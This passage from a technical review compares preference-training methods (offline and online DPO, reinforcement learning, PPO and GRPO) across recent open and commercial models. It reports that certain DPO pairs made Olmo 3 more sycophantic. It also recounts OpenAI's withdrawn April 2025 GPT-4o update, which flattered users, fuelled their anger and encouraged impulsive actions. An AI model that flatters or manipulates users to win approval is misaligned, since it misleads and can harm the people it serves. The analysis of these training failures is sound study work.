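The two stages together added 4.0 points, close to the sum of their separate gains, so the model seems to learn mostly different things from each. These results come from single runs, and the DPO stage also drew on another model, Qwen3-32B, which wrote the chosen answers. In a related test, further supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone lowered the average from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the full pairs raised it to 72.9.

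The gap in quality between the two answers in each pair mattered more than how good the answers were. For the Instruct model, the team first updated an older dataset using a better judge and better models to write the answers. This barely changed the average score (55.4, compared with 55.5 for the old data), probably because nearly all the new answers were good. Adding weak models to the pool and always rejecting the worst answer raised the average to 57.4. Delta-learning pairs alone gave 57.6, and combining the two kinds of pairs gave 60.4.

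None of the benchmarks in that comparison measured sycophancy. Blank and colleagues found that Olmo 3 7B became more sycophantic during DPO and remained so through reinforcement learning. They also found that the GPT-judged pairs alone produced less than half of the increase. The delta-learning pairs thus improved the benchmark scores but also made the model more sycophantic.

A DPO model's scores can also be a poor guide to how well it will perform after reinforcement learning. Chosen answers in Olmo 3's data were often several hundred tokens longer than rejected ones, so the team limited the difference to 100 tokens in conversational data. The resulting DPO model wrote shorter answers and did worse on mathematics, but it performed better after reinforcement learning. The team suspects that concise answers made better use of the 8,000 tokens allowed at that stage.

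### Preference training after reinforcement learning

Meta changed the order of its training stages for Llama 4, released in 2025. According to *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), which compiles the company's public materials, Meta used light supervised fine-tuning, then online reinforcement learning, then light DPO. Meta explains that supervised fine-tuning and DPO "can over-constrain the model", in a passage quoted in *llama 4*, a page of notes on the models.

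Meta's remark is plausible, because in online training a policy learns only from the answers it tries, and an earlier stage can make those answers too similar. But Olmo 3's DPO model wrote less varied answers and was still more likely to find a correct one in several attempts at competition mathematics. It also remained the better starting point for reinforcement learning. Meta gives no figures, so it is hard to tell whether the two teams disagree about DPO or had different models and data.

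The Apertus team also put preference training last. In its online DPO stage, the 8B model writes 12 answers to each prompt, and an AI judge, not a trained reward model, scores them for helpfulness.

To see what this stage contributes, the team started from one fine-tuned 8B model and trained it in several ways. It then tested the results on IFEval and on Multi-IF, which tests instruction following over several turns:

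| Training after supervised fine-tuning | IFEval | Multi-IF |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.2 | 74.0 |
| Offline DPO | 80.0 | 77.2 |
| Online DPO | 86.1 | 81.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 85.8 | 83.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, then online DPO | 89.6 | 84.5 |

Online DPO beat offline DPO by 6.1 and 4.2 points, in line with the controlled comparisons. Besides not being fresh, the offline answers came from 24 other models, and a larger judge had scored them on four qualities instead of one. Online DPO also roughly matched reinforcement learning here, which is striking because the reinforcement learning used programs to check the constraints, while online DPO relied on an AI judge that did not.

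The same method failed at first on the 70B model, which began giving short, brittle answers. The team therefore added a stage of offline DPO first. This probably helped because reinforcement learning had left the policy with answers averaging 253 tokens, and stored answers from other models could provide longer examples to learn from. After both preference stages, answers averaged 495 tokens and the AlpacaEval score had risen from 25.9 to 59.4. AI judges tend to score long answers higher, so part of that gain may be due to length alone.

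The extra offline DPO stage took little compute compared with the online DPO stage it prepared for. It ran on 16 computing nodes and the online stage ran on 144, although the online run finished in under 12 hours.

Choosing the best of 12 answers also favours any answer the judge overrates. *Apertus 1.5* reports that the rate of broken outputs fell during preference training, from 1.7% to 0.6% for the smaller model and from 10.6% to 3.3% for the larger one. This is evidence against gross failures, but weaker evidence against flattery, which is much harder to detect than a broken answer.

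The 8B model then had a short final training stage to align it more closely with a written charter of values. A judge reads the model's answer and the charter and suggests an improvement. The starting model, shown this advice, recomputes the probability of each token in the original answer, and training moves the policy towards those probabilities. The team left this stage out of the 70B release because it had made the model worse at mathematics. After the release, they traced the problem to a mismatch between two training programs' tokeniser settings. Without that explanation, readers of the recipe could have concluded that the method doesn't suit large models.

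### What remains of PPO and SimPO

Recipes from larger laboratories have moved further from DPO. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) traces the change from InstructGPT onwards. In 2024, Llama 3 was trained in six rounds. In each round, a reward model selected the best of several sampled answers, and the model was trained on them with supervised fine-tuning, then with DPO. In January 2025, DeepSeek R1 made large-scale reinforcement learning the main stage.

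Several 2026 recipes instead train specialist models, for example in mathematics or coding, and then combine them in one model. As in online training, the combined model learns from answers it has just generated, but a specialist acting as a teacher replaces the reward. Training moves the model's token probabilities towards those of the relevant specialist. MiMo Flash v2 introduced the approach, and DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra expanded it to more than ten teachers. GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 use supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. Lambert and Timbers list no DPO stage for any of these five models, but their outlines are brief and could have omitted one.

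Developers still use DPO for smaller models. *Limite 1B* (2026) describes a long stage of learning from a stronger model's answers, a short DPO run, and then reinforcement learning interleaved with supervised fine-tuning. *EngGPT2* (2026) combines supervised fine-tuning and preference-based training, then merges the weights of the resulting models.

SimPO appears in the Tülu 3 experiments but not in the final recipe. Tülu 3, Olmo 3 and the larger Apertus model all use length-normalised DPO for their offline stage. Apertus sets β to 25, five times the value in the other two.

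Developers have kept PPO's clipped update more often than its value model. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) follows the Tülu 3 recipe but replaces PPO with GRPO for its 32-billion-parameter model. Olmo 3 uses a modified GRPO, and Apertus compares each answer's reward with the average for the other answers to the same prompt. These two recipes also drop the KL penalty during reinforcement learning. The Olmo team found that this caused neither instability nor over-optimisation, but they were training on a broad mix of tasks. When they trained on instruction constraints alone, AlpacaEval scores fell as IFEval scores rose.

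None of the three open recipes in the first table uses PPO in its original role, which was to optimize a language model against a reward model trained on preference pairs. Several leading laboratories disclose too little to show whether they still use PPO this way.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version's responses flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt late on 27 April to reduce the harm, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

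OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Its longer second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), lists changes to the use of feedback, memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. One added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

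A small change in weights can reverse which answer training favours. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, while user feedback scores the flattering one 2 points higher. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the honest answer leads by 0.4. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer leads by 0.2. These numbers are invented because OpenAI has not published the real ones. The person who votes also asked the question, and Shapira and colleagues expected the bias towards agreement to be strongest in that case.

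OpenAI disclosed that it trains with supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning on the model's own new answers, which are rated using several signals, so the training was online. OpenAI did not name the algorithm, give the signals' weights, identify the primary signal, or say whether a reward model was trained to predict the votes in either account.

The incident is good evidence that user approval can be a misleading training signal for a deployed model, but it is weak evidence about how PPO compares with DPO. Preference pairs built from the same votes would also have favored agreement. Sampling may have added to the problem by finding answers that pleased users even more than those they had already rated, but OpenAI has published nothing that separates this effect from that of the votes themselves.

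OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of those used to approve a release tracked sycophancy. A small trial with users also went well, but it measured much the same kind of approval as the new reward signal, so it was likely to share that signal's errors. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update because the users in the trial had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

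It has since promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch, even when those concerns rest on a tester's impression and the user trials look good.
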